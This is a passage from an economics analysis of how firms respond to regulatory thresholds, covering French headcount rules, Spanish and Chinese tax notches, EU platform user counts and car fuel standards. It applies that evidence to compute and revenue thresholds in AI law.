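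Some of this evidence is ambiguous, because a firm that employed 51 people and declared 49 would appear to have higher productivity and investment per worker than it really had. Garicano and colleagues doubted that many firms did this, because France had 2,190 inspectors in 2009, about one for every 100 firms with ten or more employees. But Ceci-Renaud and Chevalier found that the spike almost disappears in payroll records.

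### Why the cluster accounts for little of the loss

The best-known estimate from this research is a welfare loss of 3.4% of GDP, but firms that stopped at 49 employees caused very little of it. The table shows the model's results under two assumptions about wages.

| Effect of the regulation | Wages fully flexible | Wages fall by only 70% as much |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | −1.8% | −1.3% |
| Unemployment | none | 2.6% |
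| Size of firms below the line | +9.0% | +6.3% |
| Size of firms above the line | −2.5% | −5.2% |
| Compliance cost, as a share of GDP | 1.30% | 1.30% |
| Lost output, as a share of GDP | 0.02% | 2.15% |
| Total loss, as a share of GDP | 1.33% | 3.45% |

When wages are flexible, nearly all of the loss is compliance cost, which firms with 49 employees do not pay. Firms with 60 or more employees had about two-thirds of the workers in the sample, while those with 49 to 59 had only 4%. A 2.3% charge on most of the country's wage bill is expensive even if no firm bunches. Some managers run firms that are too small and others run firms that are too large, but this lowers output by only 0.02% of GDP. This loss is small because the ablest managers still run the largest firms, and small firms take on most of the workers whom large firms don't hire.

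When wages cannot fall far enough, small firms have less reason to take on those workers, and some of them become unemployed. Their lost output adds 2.15% of GDP to the estimated loss. This part of the estimate rests on the bold assumption that the rules at 50 employees, combined with rigid wages, explain the entire gap in structural unemployment between France and the United States. Garicano and colleagues chose the 70% so that the model would produce that 2.6-point gap. Two other ways of choosing the percentage, one from research on the minimum wage and one from the finance ministry's economic model, gave losses of 3.7% and 4.0%.

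The compliance cost may also not be pure waste, since works councils and safety committees might benefit workers. If workers valued them, firms above the threshold could pay lower wages, but wages did not fall at 50 employees. Garicano and colleagues took this to mean that workers placed little value on the rules. They acknowledged that the test would miss benefits to people outside the firm, such as lower public spending on health care after fewer accidents.

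The welfare figure does not apply to AI law. The duties on AI developers resemble the fixed cost in this model because they do not grow with each additional computing operation. A fixed cost does not discourage growth far above the threshold, where most of the French loss arose.

### If crossing costs something only once

Gourio and Roys (2014), in *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation*, studied the same threshold and found a far smaller loss. In their model, a firm pays a one-off cost the first time it reaches 50 employees and then a payroll tax in every period it operates above that size. They adjusted the two costs until the simulated size distribution had the same break at 50 employees as the real one. The best fit was a one-off cost of about one year of an average employee's salary and a payroll tax of 0.04%. Removing the rules would raise output per worker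 by slightly less than 0.3% if the number of firms stayed the same, and by roughly a tenth of that if new firms could enter easily.

Both studies find that firms avoid reaching 50 employees, but they reach different conclusions about larger firms. Gourio and Roys fitted the break at the threshold, whereas Garicano and colleagues also used the downward shift over the whole range above it. Treating that shift as a cost of regulation requires assuming that the power law would otherwise have run straight from 10 to 1,000 employees. This is a stronger assumption about the counterfactual distribution than bunching studies usually make, because it concerns firms far from the threshold.

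Garicano and colleagues did have evidence against a purely one-off cost of reaching 50 employees. Firms that had already had 50 employees in the past five years still bunched at 49. If the cost were one-off, these firms should already have paid it and had no reason to stop there.

Whether crossing the threshold brings a yearly cost or a one-off cost matters for a company that expects to keep growing. Delaying by a year saves a full year's cost if the cost recurs, but only a year's interest on the money if the cost is one-off and the company is certain to cross eventually. A one-off cost mainly deters firms that are unsure whether they will need the larger size for long.

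### Firms that stop inventing

A firm could also hold back before it reaches the line by doing less of whatever makes it grow. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, looked for this in patents. In their model, a successful invention gives a firm one more product line and the workers to go with it. Firms at or above the threshold lose a share τ of their profit. For a firm one step below, an invention therefore brings in the profit from a new product but exposes every existing product to the charge. Compared with a small firm, the reward for inventing is

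1 − τ × n̄ one step below the line, and 1 − τ above it,

where n̄ is the number of product lines that a firm with 50 employees has. The paper's estimates put n̄ at about 14 and τ at 2.6%, so the reward falls by 37% just below the line and by only 2.6% above it. In the model, the amount of innovation per product line depends on the square of the reward, so it falls by about 60% just below the line and 5% above it.

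Aghion and colleagues matched patents to 182,347 French firms from 1994 to 2007. The share of firms with a patent rose almost in a straight line with size, dipped just below 50 employees, and then rose less steeply. Misreporting could not easily explain the dip. If firms with more than 50 employees declared 49, the group just below the threshold would include larger, more inventive firms, and its share with a patent would be higher.

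A second test used changes in foreign demand. If a firm exported cars to China, for example, a rise in China's car imports from countries other than France counted as an increase in demand for that firm. Among 20,640 exporting manufacturers, a 10% increase in market size raised patents by about 1.1% on average, with a two-year lag. In firms with 45 to 49 employees, the same increase had, if anything, a negative effect. The gap between these firms and the rest remained when Aghion and colleagues allowed each firm its own trend and when they controlled for employment growth. This test is probably the best evidence for a real response at the French threshold, because it shows how firms just below the threshold reacted to a change in demand that they had not caused.

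The national estimates are less secure. Aghion and colleagues calculated that the rules reduce innovation in France by 5.7%, which lowers annual growth from about 1.7% to 1.6%. They put the welfare loss at 2.2% of consumption or more. They derived τ from the flatter slope above the threshold, where patents rose with firm size at a rate of 1.709, compared with 1.801 below it. That difference of 0.092 is smaller than the standard error of the 1.801 estimate alone, which is 0.105. Other specifications gave values of τ between 1% and 5%.

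The rules appeared to discourage only incremental patents. Aghion and colleagues found no negative effect on radical ones, whether they judged novelty by later citations or by the text of the patent. A minor improvement might take a firm to 51 employees, where the extra profit would not cover the new costs, but a breakthrough could take it far enough past the threshold to cover them.

### A much smaller estimate

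Ceci-Renaud and Chevalier estimated how French firm sizes would change if the duties at 10, 20 and 50 employees came in gradually. They calculated how likely firms in each size class were to grow or shrink from one year to the next, smoothed out the irregularities around the three thresholds, and calculated the resulting long-run distribution. The share of firms with fewer than ten employees fell by only 0.4 percentage points, while the shares with 10 to 19 and with 20 to 250 employees each rose by 0.2 points. They considered these changes an upper bound because they had used the tax records, which showed the largest breaks at the thresholds.

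This does not directly contradict the estimate of 3.4% of GDP. Garicano and colleagues estimated the effect of removing the regulations altogether, including their cost to a firm with 1,000 employees, while Ceci-Renaud and Chevalier removed only the sudden jumps. They also counted firms, not workers or output. More than 90% of French firms have fewer than ten employees, so a shift of 0.4 points is larger relative to the medium-sized group than it may seem. But Ceci-Renaud and Chevalier's study is the closer comparison for whether a jump in duties prevents growth, and the effect they found was small.

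### What this view predicts for AI developers

People who expect AI developers to behave like the French firms predict that a company whose next model would slightly exceed 10^25 or 10^26 operations will train it with less compute, or wait. They also expect some companies with revenue just under $500 million to delay growth that would take them past that threshold.

Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (July 2024) makes a version of the compute prediction. Cohere sells its own language models, and its research arm, Cohere For AI, published the primer. It draws on a longer essay by Sara Hooker, who then led that arm. The primer mainly argues that training compute is a poor guide to what a model can do. Developers can improve a model by cleaning its training data, tuning it after the main training run, or training it on a stronger model's output, without a matching increase in compute. The primer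 notes that Llama-3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. It adds that capability is also a poor guide to risk, which depends as well on the training data, the setting in which people use the model, and the work done to make it safe.

From this, Cohere concluded that thresholds could lead developers to limit training compute and make up the lost performance with other techniques. It also said that a developer could avoid the lower threshold for biological models in the 2023 US executive order by limiting the biological data in its training set. Few known models had reached any of these thresholds at the time, and Cohere described such gaming as a possibility and did not name a developer that had done it.

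Cohere's developer gives up less than a French firm that stops at 49 employees, because it recovers some of the lost performance by other means. But a competitor above the threshold can use both the same techniques and the extra compute, so a developer that stays below it has a weaker model unless additional compute has stopped being useful.

By the logic of the French model, developers have a reason to hold back only if their preferred model is slightly over the threshold. A company that wants to train with 1.3 × 10^26 operations can get under the American threshold by cutting its compute by a little less than a quarter, while one that wants 10^27 would have to cut 90%. The incentive therefore applies to followers, companies that train models somewhat smaller than the leaders' largest. In the three American states, it is strongest for followers that already have more than $500 million in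 revenue.

Most followers would soon leave this position as their training compute grew. French firms that chose to stay at 49 employees would otherwise have wanted at most about 66, or 35% above the line. If the range for AI developers were equally wide, and a follower's planned compute grew four- to fivefold a year, the follower would pass through it in two to three months. It would be more likely to postpone or skip a model than to stay below the line for years. The patent results suggest the same pattern, in which a developer trains one model at 9 × 10^25 operations and makes the next several times larger, without training one at 1.1 × 10^26 in between.

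## The view that firms change the reported figure

The spike at 49 employees appears in the headcounts that French employers report on their tax returns. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, counted employees from social security records instead and found no spike. They concluded that many firms declaring 49 employees already had 50 or more.

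Employers in France report every job to the social security system, with its start and end dates, hours and pay, because workers' pensions and benefits depend on this information. On the tax return, they report only one number for their workforce, the average of the headcounts on the last day of each quarter. Askenazy and colleagues calculated the same average from the social security records, so a difference in definitions could not explain any gap between the two sources. The distribution of firm sizes calculated from these records was smooth at 50 employees.

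### Errors that lead to 49

The two numbers differed for most firms, even far from the threshold. Among firms with 30 to 70 employees, only 10% to 20% declared exactly the rebuilt number, though about half came within one employee and three-quarters within three. Some employers probably kept poor records or left out trainees, so the differences alone don't show that anyone was avoiding the rules.

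But the share of firms that declared too few employees rose from about 50% to about 70% as their rebuilt size approached the threshold of 50. The share under-reporting by exactly one employee jumped at a rebuilt size of 50, by two at 51, and by three at 52, and each of these errors brought the declared figure to 49. Smaller peaks of the same kind appeared even among firms that would have had to leave out more than 20 people.

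Askenazy and colleagues also considered the opposite explanation, that the cluster was real and errors in the rebuilt data had spread it out. Random errors would move some firms that really had 49 employees up to 50, where they would seem to under-report by one, and others down to 48, where they would seem to over-report by one. In the data, under-reporting jumps at 50, but over-reporting does not jump at 48.

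This finding weakens some of the evidence for held-back growth. Garicano and his co-authors had found that firms with 49 employees were unusually likely to have exactly 49 a year later. Askenazy and colleagues found a similar pattern in declared sizes, but not in rebuilt sizes. Firms just below the line were two to three times as likely to declare no change. On average, firms that declared 49 employees added about as many workers over the next year as firms that declared 50 or more. A small real effect may remain, because even the rebuilt growth rates varied slightly less among firms just below the line.

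Under-reporting also seems to be temporary for most firms. Askenazy and colleagues followed firms with a rebuilt size of 50 to 54 and compared those that declared fewer than 50 employees with those that declared 50 or more. Ten years later, the two groups were almost equally likely to declare a size above the threshold. They grew at similar rates after the year of comparison, but the under-reporting firms had grown much faster before it. Because the groups already differed, the comparison can't show how the threshold affected growth.

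### Why employers could understate their size safely

The labour code's count of full-time equivalents, not the number on the tax return, legally triggered the main duties at 50 employees. This measure counts part-time workers in proportion to their hours. For most of the period, a firm had to set up a works council if it had reached 50 on this measure in at least 12 months of the previous three years.

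In practice, though, works councils followed the declared number. Among firms with a single site, the share with a works council the following year jumped from about 25% to 60% when the declared size reached 50, but did not jump when the rebuilt full-time equivalent reached 50. Payments under the compulsory profit-sharing scheme showed the same pattern. Even among firms with about 70 full-time equivalents, more than half had filed no report of a works council election.

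The likely reason is that the declared number was public. Firms file their accounts with the commercial courts, and free websites show whether a firm has 20 to 49 employees or 50 to 99. A trade union looking for firms that ought to have a works council could see these brackets but not the payroll records. Staff representatives could see the list of employees but not the hours of part-time workers. On the workers' side, only an auditor appointed by the works council had a right to all the information, and a firm avoiding the rules had no works council.

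Employers also risked very little by misreporting their headcount on tax returns, although Garicano and his co-authors had argued that heavy fines and prison sentences would deter them. The headcount did not affect how much tax a firm owed, so tax inspectors had no reason to check it and a false number brought no fine. An exception came in 2010 with a tax on value added that the state divided among municipalities according to where a firm's employees worked. Firms faced a fine of €200 for each worker they left out.

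Payroll declarations are much riskier to falsify. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) report in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, a policy brief on the same research, that an employer who leaves someone out pays a percentage of the missing amount and a fixed sum for each wrong line. Labour inspectors could have used these records to check firm sizes, but Askenazy and colleagues searched thousands of pages of the inspectorate's reports and found no evidence that inspectors did so.

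Some of the firms may have had an honest argument for their figure. In one dispute over profit-sharing for 2005, the works council's auditor calculated that the firm had 50.31 workers in November 2004, while the employer's auditor calculated 49.98. For January 2005, their figures were 50.00 and 49.67. Workers went to court in 2009, and France's supreme civil court accepted the works council's figures in 2017. When a rule is this hard to apply, an employer can get below the threshold without inventing anything, by resolving each doubtful point in its own favour.

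### A faint effect between 30 and 49 employees

In *Comment se comportent les entreprises à l'approche des seuils d'effectif ?* (2025), a study for the government policy institute France Stratégie, Mikayelyan, Moura and Zbalah repeated the comparison with newer data. In the 2018 tax returns, 1,213 firms declared 49 employees and 537 declared 50. Payroll data for the same year showed no marked cluster, whether the researchers used full-time equivalents, an annual average or the headcount on 31 December. They considered the payroll data far more reliable, because firms leave the headcount off a third of tax returns and nobody checks it on the rest.

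They did find a weaker irregularity further below the threshold. They fitted a power law to firms with 12 to 150 employees, leaving out those with 30 to 70. Between 2015 and 2022, France had on average about 4,370 more firms with 30 to 49 employees than the power law predicted. If all the extra firms had crossed the threshold, France would have had 15% more firms with at least 50 employees in 2018.

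Growth rates showed a similar irregularity. Among firms with 26 to 29 employees in 2015, 40% had reached 30 employees by 2018. The share reaching the next multiple of ten was also 40% for firms with 36 to 39 employees and 39% for those with 46 to 49, but 48% for those with 56 to 59.

The rules at 50 employees are unlikely to explain all of this. A firm with 32 employees can hire another 17 people before those rules apply, so a sudden cost at 50 gives it little reason to stop. Mikayelyan and colleagues acknowledged that other economic or institutional causes could produce the same bulge. They also checked whether firms kept expanding without crossing the threshold by creating subsidiaries, replacing workers with machines, or using trainees or apprentices who don't count towards it. The data showed no sign of any of these. For example, capital per worker did not rise unusually fast between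 30 and 50 employees.

### The five-year rule

Under France's 2019 PACTE law, which took effect in January 2020, a firm generally counts as having crossed a threshold only after five consecutive years at or above it. One full calendar year below the threshold resets the count. The rule applies to profit-sharing, for instance, but not to works councils, for which the labour code kept its own method of counting.

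A firm expecting a brief peak in demand therefore has less reason to hide its fiftieth worker, and the gap in tax returns did narrow. In 2016, 39 firms declared 50 or 51 employees for every 100 that declared 48 or 49. The figure was 38 in 2017, 41 in 2018, 45 in 2019 and 52 by 2022.

Mikayelyan and colleagues suggested that the law had made employers less anxious about declaring their true size, but they did not test this. The ratio began to rise in 2018, before the law existed. That year, the agency that collects social security contributions started sending firms an official headcount, which some may simply have copied onto their tax returns. Either the law or the headcounts could explain the trend, and both applied across the country, so there are no unaffected firms to compare against.

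The law's effect on actual hiring is equally unclear. Firms grew faster after 2020, but those with 30 to 50 employees did not speed up more than others, and the whole labour market was recovering from the pandemic. The data also end in 2022, but a firm that first reached 50 employees in 2020 would not have completed its five years until the end of 2024.

### What remains of the 3.4% of GDP

If many of the firms that reported 49 employees were really larger, the spike at 49 is poor evidence that the threshold stopped them from growing. But the estimate that the rules cost France 3.4% of GDP depends much less on that spike than on the downward shift in the number of firms well above 50 employees.

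Garicano and colleagues also repeated their calculation with payroll data. The spike was smaller in those data, which changed their estimate of the fixed cost but left the estimated tax per worker about the same. They noted that the official full-time equivalents they used left out almost a quarter of jobs, mostly short or poorly paid ones. Their headcount for 31 December did not have this problem, but it covered only one day of the year.

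Askenazy and colleagues dispute that there is a downward shift in accurate data. After rebuilding firm sizes from all recorded jobs, they saw neither a spike nor a lasting drop. But they judged this from graphs covering 30 to 70 employees, where a shift of the estimated size would be hard to see. Near 50 employees, the number of firms normally falls by about 3.6% with each extra employee, so a 9% shift is only as large as the normal decline over two or three employees. Mikayelyan and colleagues did not settle the question either, because they fitted a single power law to firms on both sides of the threshold.

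The 3.4% figure therefore remains possible, though it still depends on the assumed power law. Garicano and his co-authors argued that hidden workers would not change their result much, since a firm could treat them as another input, like extra machines. When they allowed firms to replace labour with capital, the estimated loss fell from 3.4% to 2.5% of GDP.

It is also unclear what the figure measures. Firms that declared 40 to 49 employees made about €6,400 of profit per employee, compared with €5,300 for those that declared more than 50. For a firm with 50 employees, the difference is €55,000 a year. Askenazy and colleagues attributed about €40,000 of it to works councils and profit-sharing. They put the works council's budget at €29,000, which seems too high. The budget was 0.2% of payroll, or about €2,900 for 50 employees earning roughly €29,000 each. With this correction, the two duties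 account for about €30,000 of the difference. Two-thirds of this is profit-sharing, which moves money from owners to workers and does not by itself reduce what the firm produces.

Managers may also avoid the rules for personal reasons, such as a dislike of paperwork or of sharing authority with a works council. If they keep the firm below the threshold to protect their own authority, the standard bunching calculation overstates what the rules cost the firm.

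Under-reporting does not easily explain the patent evidence from Aghion and his co-authors, so some French firms probably did limit their growth. But the cluster at 49 employees, which made the threshold famous, seems to consist largely of firms that had grown without reporting it.

### Tax thresholds in Spain and China

The French employers understated a number that hardly anyone checked, but Spanish firms did something similar with their revenue, which mattered a great deal to tax inspectors. A special unit of the Spanish tax authority monitors firms with more than €6 million in annual revenue and has more auditors per taxpayer than the rest of the authority. Tax rates are the same above and below this threshold, so crossing it changes only how closely the authority monitors a firm.

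Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2015), in *Under the Radar*, found a clear cluster of firms reporting revenue just below €6 million between 1995 and 2007. They estimated that the threshold led firms to reduce their reported revenue by €94,000 on average, or about 1.6%. Among firms that moved below the threshold, the average reduction was between €276,000 and €520,000.

To find out whether these firms had really sold less, they looked at spending on materials and wages as a share of revenue. Firms that held back real sales to stay below €6 million would have been more productive than others of their size, so they would have needed less material and labour for each euro of revenue. Both shares should then have been low just below the threshold and risen once revenue passed it. The wage share did rise, but the material share fell sharply. This pattern fits firms that concealed some of their sales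 and wages while declaring their purchases in full or exaggerating them, not firms that only cut real sales.

The cluster was larger in industries such as heavy manufacturing and wholesale trade than among restaurants and retailers, even though a restaurant can hide a cash sale more easily than a manufacturer can hide an invoice. Closer monitoring is a bigger threat to a manufacturer with something to hide, because its customers keep records of their own purchases. Extra auditors can do less with a restaurant because they have few documents to follow. The version published in 2018 reports the same pattern.

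The Spanish threshold also made false figures harder to catch. A firm that reported €5.9 million instead of €6.2 million avoided the auditors most likely to notice the missing €300,000.

In China, a firm could qualify for a corporate tax rate of 15% instead of 25% if it spent at least a set share of its sales on research and development. After a reform in 2008, this minimum ranged from 3% for large firms to 6% for small ones. Chen, Liu, Suárez Serrato and Xu (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, found many firms clustered just above these minimums.

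Some of the reported research was real, but firms had also relabelled other administrative spending as research. In company accounts, this administrative spending dropped at exactly the point where reported research reached the minimum. Chen and his co-authors estimated that relabelling accounted for 24.2% of reported research. Unlike the French headcounts, the Chinese figures reflected a substantial real response as well as false reporting. Tax officials reviewed applications, and firms had to show some evidence of research to get the lower rate.

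### Platforms that count their own users

The closest digital precedent is the European Union's Digital Services Act, which places its strictest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, roughly a tenth of the population. Each service counts its own users and publishes the result at least every six months.

Telegram, a messaging service that also hosts public channels, declared 41 million users in February 2024. In its next update it said only that it had significantly fewer than 45 million. OpenAI declared 41.3 million users for ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to March 2025. Both figures were close enough to the 45 million threshold to raise suspicion.

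Fast growth could explain the ChatGPT search figure, though. OpenAI declared about 120 million users for the following six months, far above the threshold. A fast-growing service has to pass through the range just below the threshold, so a single figure there doesn't show that anyone adjusted it. Telegram's figure is harder to interpret because the service combines private messages, which fall outside the platform rules, with public channels, which fall within them. The number of users therefore depends on which activity Telegram counts.

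The European Commission can ask a service to explain its reported user count and can use other information to decide whether it has reached 45 million users. Pornhub declared 33 million in 2023, but the Commission made its own inquiries and placed it under the stricter rules that December. Commission officials also questioned Telegram's count. These cases are too few to establish a cluster, but they show that a regulator with outside evidence and the power to use it can overrule a low figure.

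### Declared compute and declared revenue

On this view, an AI developer near a threshold would change the figure it reports before changing the model it planned to train, provided that nobody else could check the figure. This would cost less than making the model smaller. The French evidence suggests that the people involved need not think they are cheating, since a complicated definition leaves room for favourable choices.

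The prediction is stronger for training compute than for revenue. Tax authorities, auditors and investors examine a company's revenue, and a company seeking investment usually wants it to look high. It would be risky to tell investors that revenue was $550 million and a regulator that it was $480 million. No comparable group routinely examines training compute, and there is no agreed standard for measuring it. Compute is therefore more like the headcount on a French tax return, and revenue is more like the payroll record.

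Firms can change a reported figure only so far, so the temptation to do it, like the temptation to hold back, is greatest just over the threshold. In France, the peaks in under-reporting became smaller as firms grew further past 50 employees, probably because a firm with 70 finds it harder to pass for one with 49. Similarly, a developer that used 1.1 × 10^26 operations might report less than 10^26 by resolving doubtful points in its own favour, but one that used 10^27 could not plausibly do so.

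AI developers also have more to lose than the French employers did. The EU's maximum fine rises with a provider's turnover, and a developer's staff may know enough to contradict its figure. These risks should deter lies more than self-serving interpretations.

The American laws have a weakness similar to that of the Spanish tax threshold, because they impose duties only on developers that have crossed their thresholds. A developer that concludes it has used less than 10^26 operations doesn't have to submit its calculation to anyone, and Illinois's independent audits cover only companies that already qualify as large frontier developers. A developer could therefore use a favourable calculation to keep a model outside the law, without declaring a figure that a regulator could check or a researcher could count.

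## The view that producers redesign the product

A company can also reach the favourable side of a threshold by changing what it makes. The figure it reports is then accurate, but the product differs from the one it would have sold without the rule. Cars provide good evidence of this, because fuel rules in several countries depend on a car's weight, size or type, and carmakers can change all three.

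Economists call this attribute-based regulation, meaning that a rule's strictness depends on a feature other than its target. Japan, for example, wants cars to use less fuel but sets a lower fuel-economy standard for heavier cars. Ito and Sallee (2018), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, studied how carmakers responded. Their definition also covers laws that exempt small firms, and it fits the compute triggers in AI law. Those laws target dangerous capabilities but apply based on the number of operations used in training.

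### Heavier cars in Japan

Japan has had weight-based fuel-economy standards since 1979. Under the schedule that makers had to meet by 2010, the fuel-economy target fell in steps as weight rose. A car of 1,510 kg had to travel 13 km on a litre of fuel, but a car of 1,520 kg had to travel only 10.5 km. Suppose a 1,510 kg car travels 12 km on a litre, missing its target by 1 km. If the maker adds 10 kg, the car beats its new target by almost 1.5 km, although it now burns slightly more fuel. The rule applied to the average of all the cars a company sold, so the maker could use this surplus to offset a model that missed its target.

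Ito and Sallee used government data on all new vehicles sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013, covering 1,100 to 1,700 versions a year. A working paper with the same title, Ito and Sallee (2014), gives the estimates for each step. The table shows the estimates for ordinary cars under the old schedule, from 2001 to 2008.

| Step (kg) | Target below and above the step (km per litre) | Extra models at the step | Actual number divided by expected number | Average weight added (kg) |
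|---|---|---|---|---|
| 830 | 18.8 → 17.9 | 16 | 2.1 | 52 |
| 1,020 | 17.9 → 16.0 | 87 | 2.4 | 104 |
| 1,270 | 16.0 → 13.0 | 163 | 2.5 | 147 |
| 1,520 | 13.0 → 10.5 | 285 | 3.8 | 115 |
| 1,770 | 10.5 → 8.9 | 144 | 3.5 | 129 |
| 2,020 | 8.9 → 7.8 | 127 | 8.5 | 121 |
| 2,270 | 7.8 → 6.4 | 16 | 2.5 | 138 |

The clusters were only 10 kg wide, the finest unit in the data, so makers could evidently control weight precisely. In 2009 the government introduced a new schedule with narrower steps, and the clusters moved to the new steps. This movement, like that of the cluster that followed Pakistan's corporate tax kink, is very hard to explain by anything except the rule.

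The standards made about 10% of vehicles heavier, by 110 kg on average, according to *Size-based standards incentivize automakers to increase size of cars, study finds* (High, 2018), a University of Chicago summary of the published article. For most of these cars, that was an increase of about a tenth.

The share of cars affected is more certain than the weight they gained. At the Pakistani tax notches, researchers could see a dip where people had left. The Japanese data had no obvious dip, probably because the extra cars at each step came from all over the range below it. Ito and Sallee therefore had to assume that no car had moved up by more than one step, so they considered the result a lower bound. But the assumption also ties the estimate to the width of the steps. Under the old schedule, most steps were 250 kg wide and the average gains were mostly between 100 and 150 kg. Under the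 new one, most steps were 110 or 120 kg wide and the average gains were mostly between 50 and 70 kg.

The baseline is also a flat standard of the same strength, not the absence of fuel rules. Without rules, cars might have been heavier than under a flat standard, since cutting weight is one way to save fuel.

Extra weight protects the people inside a car but endangers those it might hit. Ito and Sallee used an American estimate that an extra 1,000 pounds (454 kg) raises the chance that a car is involved in a fatal accident by 0.09 percentage points over its lifetime. For 110 kg, the increase is about 0.02 points. They valued a life at $9.3 million, which gives a cost of $2,026 for each car that gained weight. Buyers in Japan bought around five million new cars a year, and a tenth of these had gained weight, so the total came to about $1 billion a year, excluding the cost of extra fuel.

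The 10% figure is the same in every version, but other figures changed. Ito and Sallee's February 2014 draft gave an average gain of about 100 kg, a cost of $1,525 per affected car and a total cost of $686 million. By September the average gain had risen to 110 kg and the total cost to $1 billion. Ito used the $1 billion figure again in an article for the University of Chicago around the time of publication.

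### A subsidy for cars that met a target

The clusters show that makers added weight, but not how they chose between adding weight and improving fuel economy. Ito and Sallee used a subsidy introduced in 2009 to study that choice. A buyer received $1,000 if the car met the new fuel-economy target for its weight, and more if it beat the target by 10% or 20%. Unlike the older rule, the subsidy applied to each model separately. A maker whose car fell short could improve its fuel economy, add enough weight to reach the next step, where the target was lower, or combine the two.

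Ito and Sallee matched 675 models sold in 2008 with their 2012 versions. Cars that started close to the subsidy line were the most likely to qualify, and those that did usually ended up just above it. Most of them had gained both weight and fuel economy.

Kei cars, very small cars with engines below 0.66 litres, are a useful comparison because the target hardly changed with weight in their range, so adding weight brought little benefit. Most kei cars that gained the subsidy had improved their fuel economy and become slightly lighter. Ito and Sallee acknowledged that kei car buyers may care more about fuel than other buyers, but this contrast is what we would expect if the rule caused the weight gain in other cars.

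They then used the route that each car took to estimate what the changes cost makers and buyers together. They assumed that this cost was lowest at the car's original design and grew roughly with the square of the distance from it:

cost = A × (change in weight)² + B × (change in fuel use)² + C × (change in weight) × (change in fuel use)

Adding 100 kg cost about $1,600 per car, and saving one litre of fuel per 100 km cost about $1,500. When costs rise with the square of the change, adding 50 kg costs a quarter as much as adding 100 kg, or about $400. This explains why makers changed both weight and fuel economy a little instead of changing only one a lot.

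Ito and Sallee used these costs to simulate three policies that would each cut average fuel use by about a tenth. They treated the standard as a minimum for every car, which is stricter than Japan's rule for company averages. The second column of costs comes from a version of the model that accounts for the incentives the company-average rule had already created.

| Policy | Average weight added | Cost per car | Cost per car, allowing for the company-average rule |
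|---|---|---|---|
| Standard that depends on weight | 33–35 kg | $1,843 | $3,975 |
| Flat standard | none | $3,590 | $7,272 |
| Flat standard with tradable credits | none | $731 | $1,309 |

A flat standard costs so much because it requires large changes from heavy cars and none from many light ones. A weight-based standard spreads the work more evenly, but in the simulation about 30% of its cost came from adding unwanted weight. With tradable credits, companies that can save fuel cheaply save more and sell their surplus credits to those that can't. In the working paper's simulation, a weight-based standard cost two and a half to three times as much as a flat standard with trading. High reports that the published article put it at twice as much. The dollar amounts roughly doubled between the two versions of the model, so they are less reliable than the ranking of the three policies.

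### Small changes at American and Canadian tax steps

Makers changed the feature that determined the target in Japan, but in North America they made small improvements to fuel economy itself. The US Gas Guzzler Tax applies to inefficient passenger cars and has had the same steps since 1991. There is no tax on a car rated at 22.5 miles per gallon, but the tax on one rated at 22.4 is $1,000. The tax rises again just below 21.5, 20.5 and each further step of one mile per gallon, up to $7,700 for the least efficient cars.

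Sallee and Slemrod (2012), in *Car notches*, found that carmakers adjusted fuel-economy ratings just enough to qualify for better treatment. The working-paper version (Sallee and Slemrod 2010) reports that 150 taxed models between 1991 and 2009 had a rating exactly at a step, while 99 fell short of one by a tenth of a mile per gallon. If both outcomes had been equally likely, the chance of a difference this large would have been less than one in a thousand.

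The cluster was larger at 22.5 miles per gallon, where the tax disappears. Among cars within one mile per gallon of that line, 82% were above it, but the fitted curve predicted 57%. So more than half of the cars predicted to fall just below the line were above it. Avoiding the tax saved $1,000, more than a maker could save at most other steps. Some makers may also have wanted to keep the official "gas guzzler" label off their cars.

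Sallee and Slemrod did not find the same pattern in cars that were too efficient for the tax or in light trucks, which are exempt. Models with higher sales were more likely to be on the favourable side of a threshold. This makes sense if a design change has a fixed cost, since a maker can spread that cost over more cars. The exceptions to the pattern were mostly expensive, high-performance cars that sold in small numbers.

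Carmakers can respond only with small changes because of the timing of car design. They choose the engine, body and transmission years before production, when they know fuel economy only roughly. They learn the exact rating a few months before production, after testing prototypes. At that stage they can still use lighter parts, better lubricants or different tyres, reprogram the engine, or add a panel under the car to smooth the air flow. In some sports cars with manual gearboxes, a device forces the driver to shift from first gear straight to fourth at certain speeds. Many people believe that makers fitted it to reduce the tax, and other companies sell kits to disable it. According to R&D World, Sallee and Slemrod said all of these adjustments were legal.

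Canada's programme showed how quickly makers can respond. In March 2007 the government unexpectedly announced rebates of up to $2,000 for efficient vehicles and taxes of up to $4,000 for inefficient ones, both set in steps. Makers had already designed their 2007 models, but they had about six months to adjust the 2008 ones. Of the 812 models that Sallee and Slemrod could match between the two years, 46 changed bracket, 41 of them to a better one. Among models that had been within 0.3 litres per 100 km of a better bracket and whose rating then changed, 26 ended up at the threshold or just past it, and only three fell just short.

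These changes saved little fuel for what they cost. Across its full range, the American tax rises by an average of about $770 for each mile per gallon a car loses, or $77 for each tenth. At the 22.5 line, a maker could save $1,000 by improving a car by a tenth of a mile per gallon, so it had reason to spend far more on the improvement than the fuel was worth. Sallee and Slemrod concluded that these last-minute adjustments did more harm than good.

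Makers could also avoid the tax by changing a vehicle's legal category. In 1985, when the tax began to cover cars rated at up to 20 miles per gallon, the market share of cars rated between 20 and 22.5 dropped sharply, and the share of light trucks in the same range jumped. In separate work, Sallee interpreted this as a sign that makers were designing vehicles to qualify as trucks. Sallee and Slemrod also mention a more obvious case from Chile, which taxed cars much more heavily than panel trucks. Makers soon offered a panel truck with glass windows in place of the panels and upholstered seats in the back.

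### The American footprint standard

The United States also has a fuel-economy standard for each company's fleet. It used to be a single figure, 27.5 miles per gallon for cars, but from about 2012 the target depended on a vehicle's footprint, the area between the points where its four tyres touch the ground. The 2012 target was 36.2 miles per gallon for a Honda Fit (40 square feet) and 29.4 for a Chrysler 300 (53 square feet). Between those two cars, each extra square foot lowered the target by about half a mile per gallon on average.

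The target falls smoothly, without steps, and this changes what a researcher can see. For a company that needs to comply, or can sell its surplus to one that does, the rule is worth

value of one mile per gallon of compliance × (fuel economy − target for that size).

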